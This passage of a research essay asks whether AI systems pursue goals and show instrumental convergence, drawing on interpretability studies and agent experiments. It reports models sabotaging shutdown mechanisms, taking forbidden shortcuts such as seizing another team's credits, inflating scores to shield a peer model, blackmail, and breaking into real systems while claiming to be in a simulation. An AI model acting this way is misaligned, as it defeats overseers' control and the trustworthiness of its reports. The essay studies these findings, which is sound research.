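In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope defend a similar view, which they call goal reductionism. They think an AI system learns many heuristics, each active in certain contexts, which people may or may not find it convenient to sum up as a goal. A self-aware system might even describe itself this way, but the goal would still be a summary of its behaviour. The opposing view, goal realism, is that goals are more basic than behaviour and explain it.

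Belrose and Pope discuss an old puzzle about frogs. A frog that snaps at flies would do just as well by snapping at small black dots, if nearly all the dots around it are flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot favour one of these aims over the other, and treated this as a problem for Darwin's theory. Belrose and Pope reply that a frog has no precise inner aim for selection to get right, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

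This is a good answer for frogs in ponds. But if an experimenter flicks black pellets past a frog, the frog will either snap at them or not, and the worry about power-seeking mostly concerns AI systems in similarly unfamiliar situations. Belrose and Pope would start from the training data. If the data shows people pursuing a goal and the system models the data well, we can usefully describe the system as pursuing a similar goal. They accept that the data may contain conflicting patterns, and that we don't yet know which of them the system will follow in new situations.

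### Objectives that are probable and predictive

Rohin Shah, first author of the DeepMind paper on goal misgeneralization, has pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that, whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that exact history above every other. For example, a creature that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that values twitching (adapted from AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*).

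This weakens one argument for expecting advanced systems to have goals. Omohundro warned that a system whose preferences take it from city to city in a loop will waste fuel, but the fuel isn't wasted if driving round that loop is what the system values most. We can't infer that a system will seek power from the fact that it maximises utility unless we also assume that it cares about outcomes in the world, such as how many parcels arrive, and not about its own movements. Training may well make a system care about such outcomes, since a policy that drives in circles delivers few parcels and earns little reward, but this doesn't follow from the mathematics of utility.

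Shah therefore thinks that an argument about an AI system's "objective" needs a definition of the word that is both probable and predictive. A definition is probable if we have good reason to expect future systems to have objectives in that sense, and predictive if knowing a system's objective would tell us what it will do in new situations. He couldn't find a definition that was both.

| What "objective" could mean | Probable? | Predictive? |
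|---|---|---|
| The reward function used in training | Yes | No |
| A measure that a circuit inside the network uses to score outcomes | No | Yes |
| Something that the network loosely optimises for | Yes | No |
| Any function that the behaviour maximises in every situation | Yes | No |
| A simple function that the behaviour maximises in every situation | No | Yes |
| A function that the behaviour maximises in training | Yes | No |

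A "no" in the middle column means Shah saw no strong argument for expecting such objectives, not that he had ruled them out. He prefers to avoid the word and instead say what a system did in training, what he expects it to do in a new situation, and why.

One reader objected that the same reasoning would stop us from saying that people have goals, which would be absurd. Shah replied that we have long experience of other people and can use our own minds as a guide, neither of which helps much with AI. Saying that Bob is trying to win a game of chess is also a modest claim, since we don't expect him to turn the universe into computers to make sure he wins.

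A reductionist can still predict instrumental convergence. Suppose that over a year, staff obstruct the office robot in forty different ways, some of them new to it, and each time it finds a way to keep delivering. "It does whatever keeps the deliveries going" is then a well-supported generalisation, and we should expect it to hold for the forty-first obstacle too. If all forty obstacles had been closed doors, we would have learned only that the robot copes with closed doors. The reductionist can predict convergence as far as the goal-like pattern extends to new cases, but it is difficult to find out how far that is.

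### A mouse, some cheese and a measure

One approach is to measure how goal-directed a system's behaviour is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea by calculating how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume that it pursues a certain goal than if we guess at random.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. They imagine a range of mice that all want cheese but differ in competence, from hopeless to perfect, and pick the one that best predicts the real mouse. This is a mouse that also gets it right 80% of the time. They score each prediction by the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did:

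- Assuming that the mouse wants cheese: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50
- Guessing at random: ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would score the same, because such consistent failure is just as unlikely to be an accident. A mouse that always turned left would score zero, because it would find the cheese only half the time.

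The score depends only on behaviour, so a mouse with a reflex to turn towards the smell of cheese would score the same as one that imagined both ends of the corridor and chose between them. All four delivery robots would also get identical scores in the office where they trained.

MacDermott and colleagues can apply the measure without knowing the goal in advance, by searching for the utility function that best predicts the behaviour. Shah's problem then returns, because any policy that always responds the same way to a given situation gets the maximum score if its own actions can count as the "goal". Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand which outcomes to consider. If they leave out the one the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

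One of their theorems is about instrumental goals. Suppose the robot's decisions this morning can affect the afternoon's deliveries only through its position and battery level at noon. The theorem implies that the robot must look at least as goal-directed towards its state at noon as towards the deliveries. This makes instrumental behaviour easier to detect, because we don't need to wait for the final outcome, but we may not be able to tell from the robot's behaviour whether it charges in order to deliver or values a full battery for its own sake.

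The measure describes behaviour only in the situations where researchers collect data, which is its main limitation for our purposes. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a goal may fit behaviour well in those situations and badly elsewhere. They suggest that examining a network's internals might eventually give more reliable answers.

### What behaviour can't settle

Predicting a system from its past behaviour can be impossible even if the system is an ideal planner and we know its goal. Bellot and colleagues prove this for agents that maximise expected utility according to an internal model of the world. They assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the training environment.

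Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It knows exactly how often each one works and how the results go together with patients' blood pressure. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that agree perfectly about everything in the training data but disagree about these patients. Working through their equations gives the following success rates:

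| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, and both world models | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, according to world model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, according to world model 2 | 80% | 40% |

An AI with world model 1 will choose B, and an AI with world model 2 will choose A. We couldn't tell which model an AI has by watching it in training, however long we watched, because the models contain different explanations of why some patients recover, and nothing in the training environment distinguishes between those explanations.

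Sometimes the data rules out a decision, and Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when it does. Observing an agent in several environments tightens the bounds. But if the agent learns only that its environment has changed, and not how, observers can't rule out any decision. The predictions become weaker still if the agent may have learned a substitute for the goal researchers have in mind.

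These results show what is possible, but we can't infer from them which world model training is likely to produce. Still, they show that knowing a system's goal is not enough to predict what it will do. We might be certain that the office robot plans to deliver as many parcels as possible, but not know whether it will unplug the router, because we don't know whether its model connects the router with being switched off.

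### Taking away the point of the behaviour

A test from animal psychology comes closer to separating habits from goals. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Away from the lever, they gave some of the rats an injection that made them ill after eating the pellets, so these rats came to dislike the pellets. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but it delivered nothing.

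The lever gave no pellets during the test, so the rats could not learn from scratch that pressing it now had unpleasant results. A rat had a reason to press less only if it connected the lever with the pellets and took into account that it no longer wanted them. The rats that no longer wanted the pellets did press less. However, Adams found that rats trained for much longer kept pressing out of habit, even when they no longer wanted the pellets.

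This procedure, called outcome devaluation, suits instrumental convergence because the traditional argument is that agents seek certain means for the sake of their ends. If the end loses its value, such an agent should lose interest in the means. For example, if the office robot is told that all deliveries are cancelled for good, a robot that charges only to make deliveries no longer has a reason to dock at noon, while one that charges by habit will still go to the lift. The agent that hoarded keys did badly on an accidental version of this test, since it kept collecting keys after it had enough for every chest. Researchers can run a similar test on language-model agents by comparing tasks where a resource is useful with tasks where it isn't.

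The test can mislead in both directions. A planner might fail by charging anyway in case the deliveries resume. A robot without a goal might pass because training taught it to stand still whenever a message contained the word "cancelled". Researchers would therefore need to remove the value of the outcome in several ways that never came up in training. Passing would show that the value of the outcome affects what the system does, but not that the system compares possible futures. A robot that acts on a goal variable without searching could pass if the news changed the variable.

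### The maze agent's cheese channels

Looking inside a network may help us predict how far its behaviour will generalise beyond training. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a cheese-finding agent of the kind Turner had discussed in his objection to the shutdown theorem. In training, the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. When it is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

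The researchers studied about 5,000 mazes in which the agent reaches a fork and has to choose between the two. Using three distances, such as how far the cheese is from the fork, they predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for walking distance. This suggests that seeing the cheese nearby draws the agent towards it, as we would expect if it had several aims that are each active in certain contexts.

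About halfway through the network are 128 "channels", each a grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Eleven of them track the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the numbers in these eleven channels with those from other mazes. The replacement changed the agent's preferred move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

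The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network to a high value. This often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, even if the real cheese was elsewhere. But they couldn't send it everywhere, and moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in ways they didn't find.

This is good evidence of a goal representation, but not of search, which these experiments didn't test for. However, an office robot that runs on heuristics must also have something inside it that registers where the green light is, and editing this would also send the robot somewhere else. The maze agent both sees the cheese and goes to it, so it is hard to tell whether it represents the cheese as a goal or only as an object that happens to attract it.

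### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

The evidence of search is much stronger in networks that play Sokoban. In the version that Bush and colleagues used, the player must push four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They trained their agent with ordinary reinforcement learning and gave it no built-in search procedure or model of the game.

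The researchers trained simple classifiers called probes to read the agent's plans from its internal activity. For each square, one probe predicts whether the agent will step onto it later, and from which direction. Another predicts whether the agent will push a box off it, and in which direction. These predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes also change as the agent computes. In some levels, the agent first forms a short route for a box, then replaces it with a longer one because the short one is blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

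To check that the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the agent's internal activity to represent the long one. Depending on which layer they edited, the agent took the long route itself in 90% to 99% of cases, and pushed a box along a longer route in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size worked at most about a third of the time. During training, the agent also began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the point when these representations formed.

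*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how a Sokoban network plans. The network stores future moves in particular channels, and the connections between these channels encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a learned model of the game. The network extends its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

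These networks show both search and a kind of goal representation, since the targets are the end points from which they build their plans. They are the clearest evidence that training alone can produce a planner. Bush and colleagues also found that the agent formed plans in levels unlike those in its training, including levels with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared, which a fixed list of responses could not do. But the edits changed the agent's route and not its aim, so they don't show that the same machinery could pursue some other goal, as a general-purpose planner could.

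### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The model received the whole grid as text, with one symbol per square, and had to reach a goal square one move at a time, reasoning in words before each move. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from completely open to maze-like.

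The model chose the best move about 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It was always right on open grids but only two-thirds of the time in full mazes. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a preference for certain directions or layouts.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. In another set of grids they removed the door, so the key had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In a third set, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key (71% against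 76%).

The 75% figure is a share of only a small number of mistakes, since the model made the best move about 97% of the time in the grids without a door. Some wrong moves would also head towards the key by chance. Still, the model was drawn to the key, an object that usually helps in games but was useless here. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress, and that the instructions didn't always override this. If so, the behaviour resembles a habit, though one that probably came from the model's training data and not from rewards for collecting keys.

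They also used probes to reconstruct a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity before it began to reason, with up to about 76% of squares correct. The map often showed the goal in several neighbouring squares, but the most likely goal position was on average less than two squares from the true one, even on the largest grids. The map showed walls less clearly. After the model had reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, perhaps because the model's internal activity then had more to do with its next move.

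The reconstructed map might explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that the model was sometimes moving sensibly toward the wrong location for the goal. But there are only four possible moves, so some of these matches must be coincidences. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed map did.

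Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 66% of the time after the model had reasoned, up from 42% before. Longer plans were slightly easier to read before reasoning, with the probe getting the first five moves all correct in 7% of cases. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline because real routes often repeat the same move, and a probe can learn this.

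The evidence is weakest on whether these representations affect what the model does. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only if they did it in every layer at once, and only at the symbols for the grid or just before the model gave its answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is much like showing it another grid. They say establishing a causal link remains an open problem.

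The study shows that the model encodes roughly where the goal is and some information about its upcoming moves. It doesn't show that these representations guide the model's actions, as a goal representation must, or that the model searches. The model might do some of its searching in its written reasoning, where these probes would miss it. But when the researchers hid part of the grid, the model retraced its steps, walked towards dead ends it had already seen, and rarely reasoned in writing about its earlier moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same kinds of mistake.

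### When the inside matters

A year of observations is enough to predict whether the office robot will dock at noon next Tuesday, whatever is inside it. The inside matters when we have to predict behaviour in situations that nobody has observed, and this should be true for reductionists as well as realists. A reductionist who found a search procedure in the robot would have a reason to expect it to get round obstacles it had never met, even without calling the procedure the robot's "true goal".

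The Sokoban networks also bear on Shah's tests. Shah thought that one kind of objective, a measure that a network uses to score possible outcomes, would help with prediction, but he saw no strong argument that trained networks would have one. The Sokoban networks are at least evidence that networks can learn to form and revise plans without being built to do so. But Sokoban is very hard to solve without planning, so these networks may not be a good guide to what networks learn from tasks where habits are good enough.

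Finding search in a network is not enough to predict power-seeking either, because a system can search only among things that its model of the world includes. The Sokoban agent's plans consist of squares, boxes and moves. It may really plan, but it couldn't plan to stop anyone from switching it off, because nothing in its world corresponds to an off switch. Language models have learned about off switches, passwords and people's intentions from text. If researchers found equally clear search in a language model, and showed that the search covered such things, they would have much better grounds for expecting the model to find new ways to stay on.

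## What do experiments with language-model agents show?

A language-model agent is a language model that can act, usually by running commands on a computer and reading the results. Researchers have watched such agents disable shutdown mechanisms, take credits from another team's budget and break into real companies' systems. This behavior has at least four possible explanations. The agent may have worked out that the act would help with its task. It may have a general drive to keep running, whatever its task. It may be following a habit from training, or imitating fictional machines that resist being switched off. Or its instructions may have been unclear, so that it thought it was doing what people wanted.

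These explanations lead to different predictions about what will happen when researchers change the experiment.

| Explanation | If the act no longer helps with the task | If the instructions clearly rule the act out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning for the task | The act stops | The act continues only if finishing matters more to the agent than obeying |
| General drive to survive | The act continues if it keeps the agent running | The act continues only if the drive is stronger than the tendency to obey |
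| Habit or imitation | The act continues while the situation looks familiar | Depends on what training reinforced in similar cases |
| Unclear instructions | Depends on how the agent reads them | The act stops |

More than one explanation can be true of the same agent. For example, an agent might plan to complete its task because its instructions were unclear about whether the task or the shutdown took priority.

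### Unfinished maths problems

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, tested thirteen language models in more than 100,000 trials. Each model had a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the mechanism to finish the task. Some did this in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told not to interfere. Surprisingly, models obeyed this instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message.

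So a missing instruction can't be the whole explanation. But these models also had instructions to finish the task, and even an explicit instruction can leave a model unsure what to do when it conflicts with another.

In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind looked into this possibility with Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. The model had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted the model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem straight away, so a run in which it first stopped to save its work was non-compliant. They ran each version 1,000 times.

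| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions say that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs each.

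The last two rows are evidence against a strong drive to survive. A model with such a drive would have as much reason to resist shutdown after finishing its maths as before, and more reason if shutdown meant permanent deletion. Rajamanoharan and Nanda allow that the models may have a mild preference for staying on, which clear instructions outweigh.

The results fit both planning to complete the task and unclear instructions, and Gemini's written reasoning contains signs of both. When it failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or at least keep its progress. Its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the non-compliant runs with the original instructions, and in 89% of the much smaller number with the advance warning. The DeepMind researchers compared this to an escape room where a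 voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early, and most players would assume that getting round this was the real puzzle.

One of the researchers behind the shutdown experiments replied that the two groups largely agreed. Both thought the behaviour came mainly from something like a push to finish the task, and his team had never claimed to have found a survival drive. But he noted that the statement giving shutdown priority hadn't eliminated resistance in every model his team tested. He also thought that some prompt can always remove a particular behaviour, so it matters how hard people had to search for the prompts that produce it. His team had found shutdown resistance on about its second attempt.

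### Narrow and general instrumental convergence

In the discussion that followed, Nanda distinguished narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists being switched off because that would prevent it from finishing a task someone has given it. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself in all sorts of situations, even if instructions can override it. He thought that instruction-following and the narrow kind were enough to explain the shutdown experiments, and that the experiments were therefore not evidence for the general kind.

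A critic replied, correctly, that the traditional argument, which is Bostrom's, has always been about the narrow kind. A model could receive a different goal in every conversation and work out each time that staying on would help achieve it. It would then act to preserve itself across conversations without having any lasting goal.

Nanda agreed that this was consistent but thought the difference mattered for safety. If a model's goals come from its instructions, people can add constraints, such as never doing anything its creators would disapprove of if they fully understood it. The critic doubted that this would work for long. An instruction to allow shutdown might stop a model from resisting shutdown, but not from finding another harmful way to pursue its goal that nobody had thought to prohibit.

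Narrow convergence seems to need a represented goal, but the goal can be temporary. The model has to represent the unfinished task in some way and connect the shutdown with failing at it. It could do this with a learned routine for reasoning about how to achieve the goal the task supplies.

General convergence, as Nanda defines it, may not require an internally represented goal, because a broad enough habit of staying switched on would count. So if researchers found self-preservation across many unrelated tasks, they would still have to find out whether it came from a goal or a habit.

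### What the earlier studies could not separate

Other experiments, like the shutdown ones, have several possible explanations. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to people losing control of AI systems. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", a judgement about the quality of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. They concluded that the evidence can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns of behaviour triggered by the design of the scenarios.

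Uuk and colleagues base their rating for self-preservation on two studies. In one, Aengus Lynch and colleagues put 16 models into invented crises at a company. Uuk and colleagues note that the models could preserve their goals only by acting harmfully, so the experiment may have measured problem-solving. In one version, Lynch and colleagues gave the models no explicit goal, and the replacement model was to have exactly the same priorities. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others doubted what they had read about their replacement or reasoned that losing them would hurt the company. Planning for an assigned task can't easily explain the blackmail, but a survival drive, imitation or suspicion of the scenario could.

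The review covers only studies found by August 2025, so it doesn't assess the later experiments described below. One of these changed one feature of the situation at a time to separate the explanations.

### Seven jobs with a shortcut

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents seven jobs of the kind a remote worker might do. Each job had an official procedure, described in documents on the agent's computer, and a shortcut that the instructions did not suggest.

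| Job | Official procedure | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Validate an audit report | Reconcile the ledger and run the validator | Transfer tokens into a restricted reserve so that the audit passes |
| Cover a shortfall in cloud-computing credits | Cut back services and request an extension | Take another team's credits without approval |
| Submit a training job by a deadline | Use the assigned account and request priority | Use an account with more privileges |
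| Continue a software rollout | Pause for maintenance if necessary | Override the maintenance controls |
| Save a training run before it ends | Export the results and request more time | Disable the cost and shutdown controls |
| Submit analyses before the computer closes down | Use the submission tool and request more time | Tamper with the shutdown controls |
| Resolve support tickets | Leave notes in the approved queue | Hide notes for future sessions |

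Some of the shortcuts, such as disabling shutdown controls, are standard examples of instrumental convergence, while others serve as comparisons. A program checked the state of the computer to determine whether an agent had taken the shortcut, so the score didn't depend on the agent's explanation.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested ten models on all seven jobs under eight conditions, running each combination three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The program found 84 of these, and the researchers added the other two after reading the records. They give the counts for the baseline and for the condition in which the official procedure didn't work. The other counts in this table follow from the differences and totals they report.

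| Condition | What the agent faced | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rules forbid the shortcut, though it would help; official procedure works | 4 |
| B | As A, but someone is watching | 6 |
| C | As A, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| D | As A, but success is critical | 4 |
| E | As D, with an added "existential" framing | 3 |
| F | As A, but the rules permit the shortcut | 17 |
| G | As F, but the shortcut doesn't help | 1 |
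| H | As A, but the official procedure can't complete the job | 37 |

### Useful and useless shortcuts

Conditions F and G are the most relevant to whether these models act out of habit. The models took the shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. The rules permit the shortcut in both conditions, so neither disobedience nor a misunderstanding of the rules can explain the difference. If the models habitually used another team's credits whenever they were available, they should have done so about equally often in both conditions.

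The comparison resembles outcome devaluation, except that the researchers made the means useless and left the outcome's value unchanged. It is evidence against explaining the behavior as a simple habit triggered by seeing the shortcut, like the grid-world model's attraction to useless keys.

However, a habit triggered by signs that a job is stuck could also pass this test. Suppose a model has learned to try every available tool when it sees those signs. If making the shortcut useless also removed them, the habit would appear in F and not in G. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to leave the job stuck and make it clear that the shortcut couldn't help. The difference is also only 16 runs, and repeated runs of one model on one job are not independent evidence.

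### When the official procedure fails

The largest increase came in condition H, where the official procedure could not complete the job. The models took the forbidden shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, compared with 4 in the baseline, an increase of 15.7 percentage points.

The order of the agents' actions also fits planning for the task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had three AI models examine all 86 cases and concluded that 83 were real attempts to do the job by a shortcut. The other three were probably false alarms, including two in which the program misclassified reading a file as writing one. In 74 of the 83 cases, the agent had tried the official procedure first. In 78, it explained in ordinary text how the shortcut would help with the job. People haven't checked these classifications thoroughly. A simple rule such as "if this way fails, try the next" could also produce the same order.

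The agents did not use every available means to complete the task, though. They left the shortcut alone in 173 of the 210 runs in condition H, and completed only about 12% of the jobs. Some may have failed to find the shortcut, but others clearly found it and decided not to use it. In one run of the cloud-computing job, GPT-5.5 faced a shortfall of 900 credits, with customers due to lose service in six hours. It cut back services, which reduced the shortfall to 500, and requested an extension that would take 72 hours to process. It then reported that the problem remained and that it had not taken another team's credits, because doing so needed approval from the finance department. GLM-5.1 took the same first steps but then transferred 500 of the other team's credits, adding that the finance department could sort it out afterwards.

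Thorstad's objection to the traditional argument would lead us to expect this result. Both agents had the same task and the same means, but GPT-5.5 gave more weight to following the rules. Alternatively, it may have a strong habit of stopping when a document requires approval, without weighing anything.

The models differed greatly. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none in 168 runs each. If a shortcut's usefulness were enough to predict whether agents take it, we would expect these models to behave more alike. How each model was trained matters a great deal.

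### Survival and vague rules

These experiments provide little evidence of a survival drive. The cloud-computing job doesn't threaten the agent, yet it is one of three jobs that together produced 73 of the 86 cases. The existential framing didn't make shortcuts more common, and telling agents that success was critical made no difference either. Whether the shortcut was needed therefore mattered much more than how strongly the prompt stressed the result.

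Vague rules led to more shortcuts, with 14 compared with 4 when the rules were clear. But vagueness can't explain most of the cases in condition H, where the rules forbade the shortcut. In 69 of the 83 confirmed cases across all conditions, the agent had opened a document stating the relevant rule or limit before it acted.

A small follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three jobs with the most shortcuts, again with the official procedure blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. The researchers then separately tried three remedies: a general reminder to report problems, an explicit rule in the prompt, and an approved way to record that the job was stuck. Each remedy reduced the shortcuts to 4 of 18 runs, so part of the problem was that the agents had no clear alternative to finishing. The remaining cases are harder to explain as a misunderstanding. In one run with the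 explicit rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed a transfer to comply, then redescribed the other team's credits as an internal resource and transferred them again.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that instrumental incentives are part of the cause, but they found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. Their results fit narrow instrumental convergence well. Because all the jobs were short, the results can't show whether the same reasoning would lead these models to seek power on a much longer project.

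### Protecting another model

In all these jobs, the shortcut helped with something the user wanted. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues, describes behaviour that worked against the user's task. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and all of them sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown without being asked. The models had only read about their past dealings with the other model.

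Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes an earlier version of the study with seven models. Each model worked for a fictional AI company, either assessing another model's performance or managing the files that contained it. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Some models inflated the other model's scores or interfered with its shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of good relations with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly, saying that the shutdown would be unethical and that the other model deserved an appeal.

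Planning for the assigned task can't explain why a model protected another model, because protecting it meant doing the task badly. Unclear instructions also don't explain the inflated scores well, though a model could have interpreted the scenario as calling for loyalty.

The results don't clearly point to a survival drive either. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of another model, but in only 1% when it did not. A general drive to survive should have affected its behavior in both cases. One possibility is that the relationship with the other model gave it a new goal that its own survival would serve. Gemini 3 Flash wrote, for instance, that its shutdown would leave the other model without its partner. That would be instrumental reasoning toward a goal that came from the situation rather than from the user.

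Imitation is an equally plausible explanation. In many stories, people protect their friends, and a model may continue such a story when its input describes a trusted colleague in danger. The researchers list role-playing and patterns from training data among the possible causes, along with an overly broad idea of harm and a real motive to preserve models. Song told Kahn that they don't know which explanation is right.

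Imitation and planning can also work together. A model might play a loyal friend by imitation, then work out what such a friend could do in the given computer system. The goal and the search for means would have different origins, so an experiment that identified one origin would not necessarily identify the other.

Kahn also reports earlier research by Google DeepMind, which found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal. Song said her team's prompts contained no such language, so it may be necessary for some of these behaviours but not others.

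### When the targets were real

Models may behave differently in a test because they suspect it is a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models instead treated real systems as part of a test. The models were taking part in cybersecurity exercises, where they had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a target computer. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave them access, and they broke into real companies' systems.

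In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public software repository. It needed an email address to open an account there and thought it needed a phone number to get one, so it looked for money to pay for the number. When this failed, it found a free email service. The model sought money, accounts and access to computers as steps towards obtaining a minor piece of information, though the exercise had mentioned none of them. This is very close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, though on a small scale.

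Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they were doing. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise. A fault prevented this, and it tried seven more times before the session ended. This is hard to reconcile with a strong general drive to keep running, since abandoning the exercise would presumably have ended the session.

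Unclear instructions explain some of the behaviour, since none of the prompts specified which systems the models could attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that one target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed parts of this incident with small changes.

| Change to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
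| Evidence that the company had existed for years | About 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | About 23%, nearly always only reading |
| A direct message forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7's behavior depended on whether it had permission, which rules out a simple drive to gain access regardless of the circumstances. Mythos 5, by contrast, did not meaningfully change its actions in response to clearer signs that the network was real, even when it acknowledged that it might do harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

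Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But fresh copies of the model, which Anthropic showed individual results without the history of the exercise, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic suspects that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it carry on. This is a problem for any study that relies on what models write about their reasons, including the shutdown experiments, because a model's explanation may be a justification for something it was going to do anyway rather than an accurate account.

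### What training contributes

If reinforcement learning rewards models for reaching goals, we might expect more of it to produce more instrumental behaviour. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers have released copies from many stages of its training. They gave each copy the same 76 prompts about matters such as avoiding shutdown, acquiring access and deceiving people. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer contained the relevant kind of instrumental reasoning.

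| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy example answers | 25.0% |
| After preference training, which teaches it to favour better answers over worse ones | 38.2% |
| After 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| After 800 steps | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. It did not steadily increase instrumental answers, and the final model gave fewer than the model had before this stage. Much of the early rise had already happened during preference training. In a larger model from the same family, the rate of instrumental answers fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end, though the researchers tested no versions in between.

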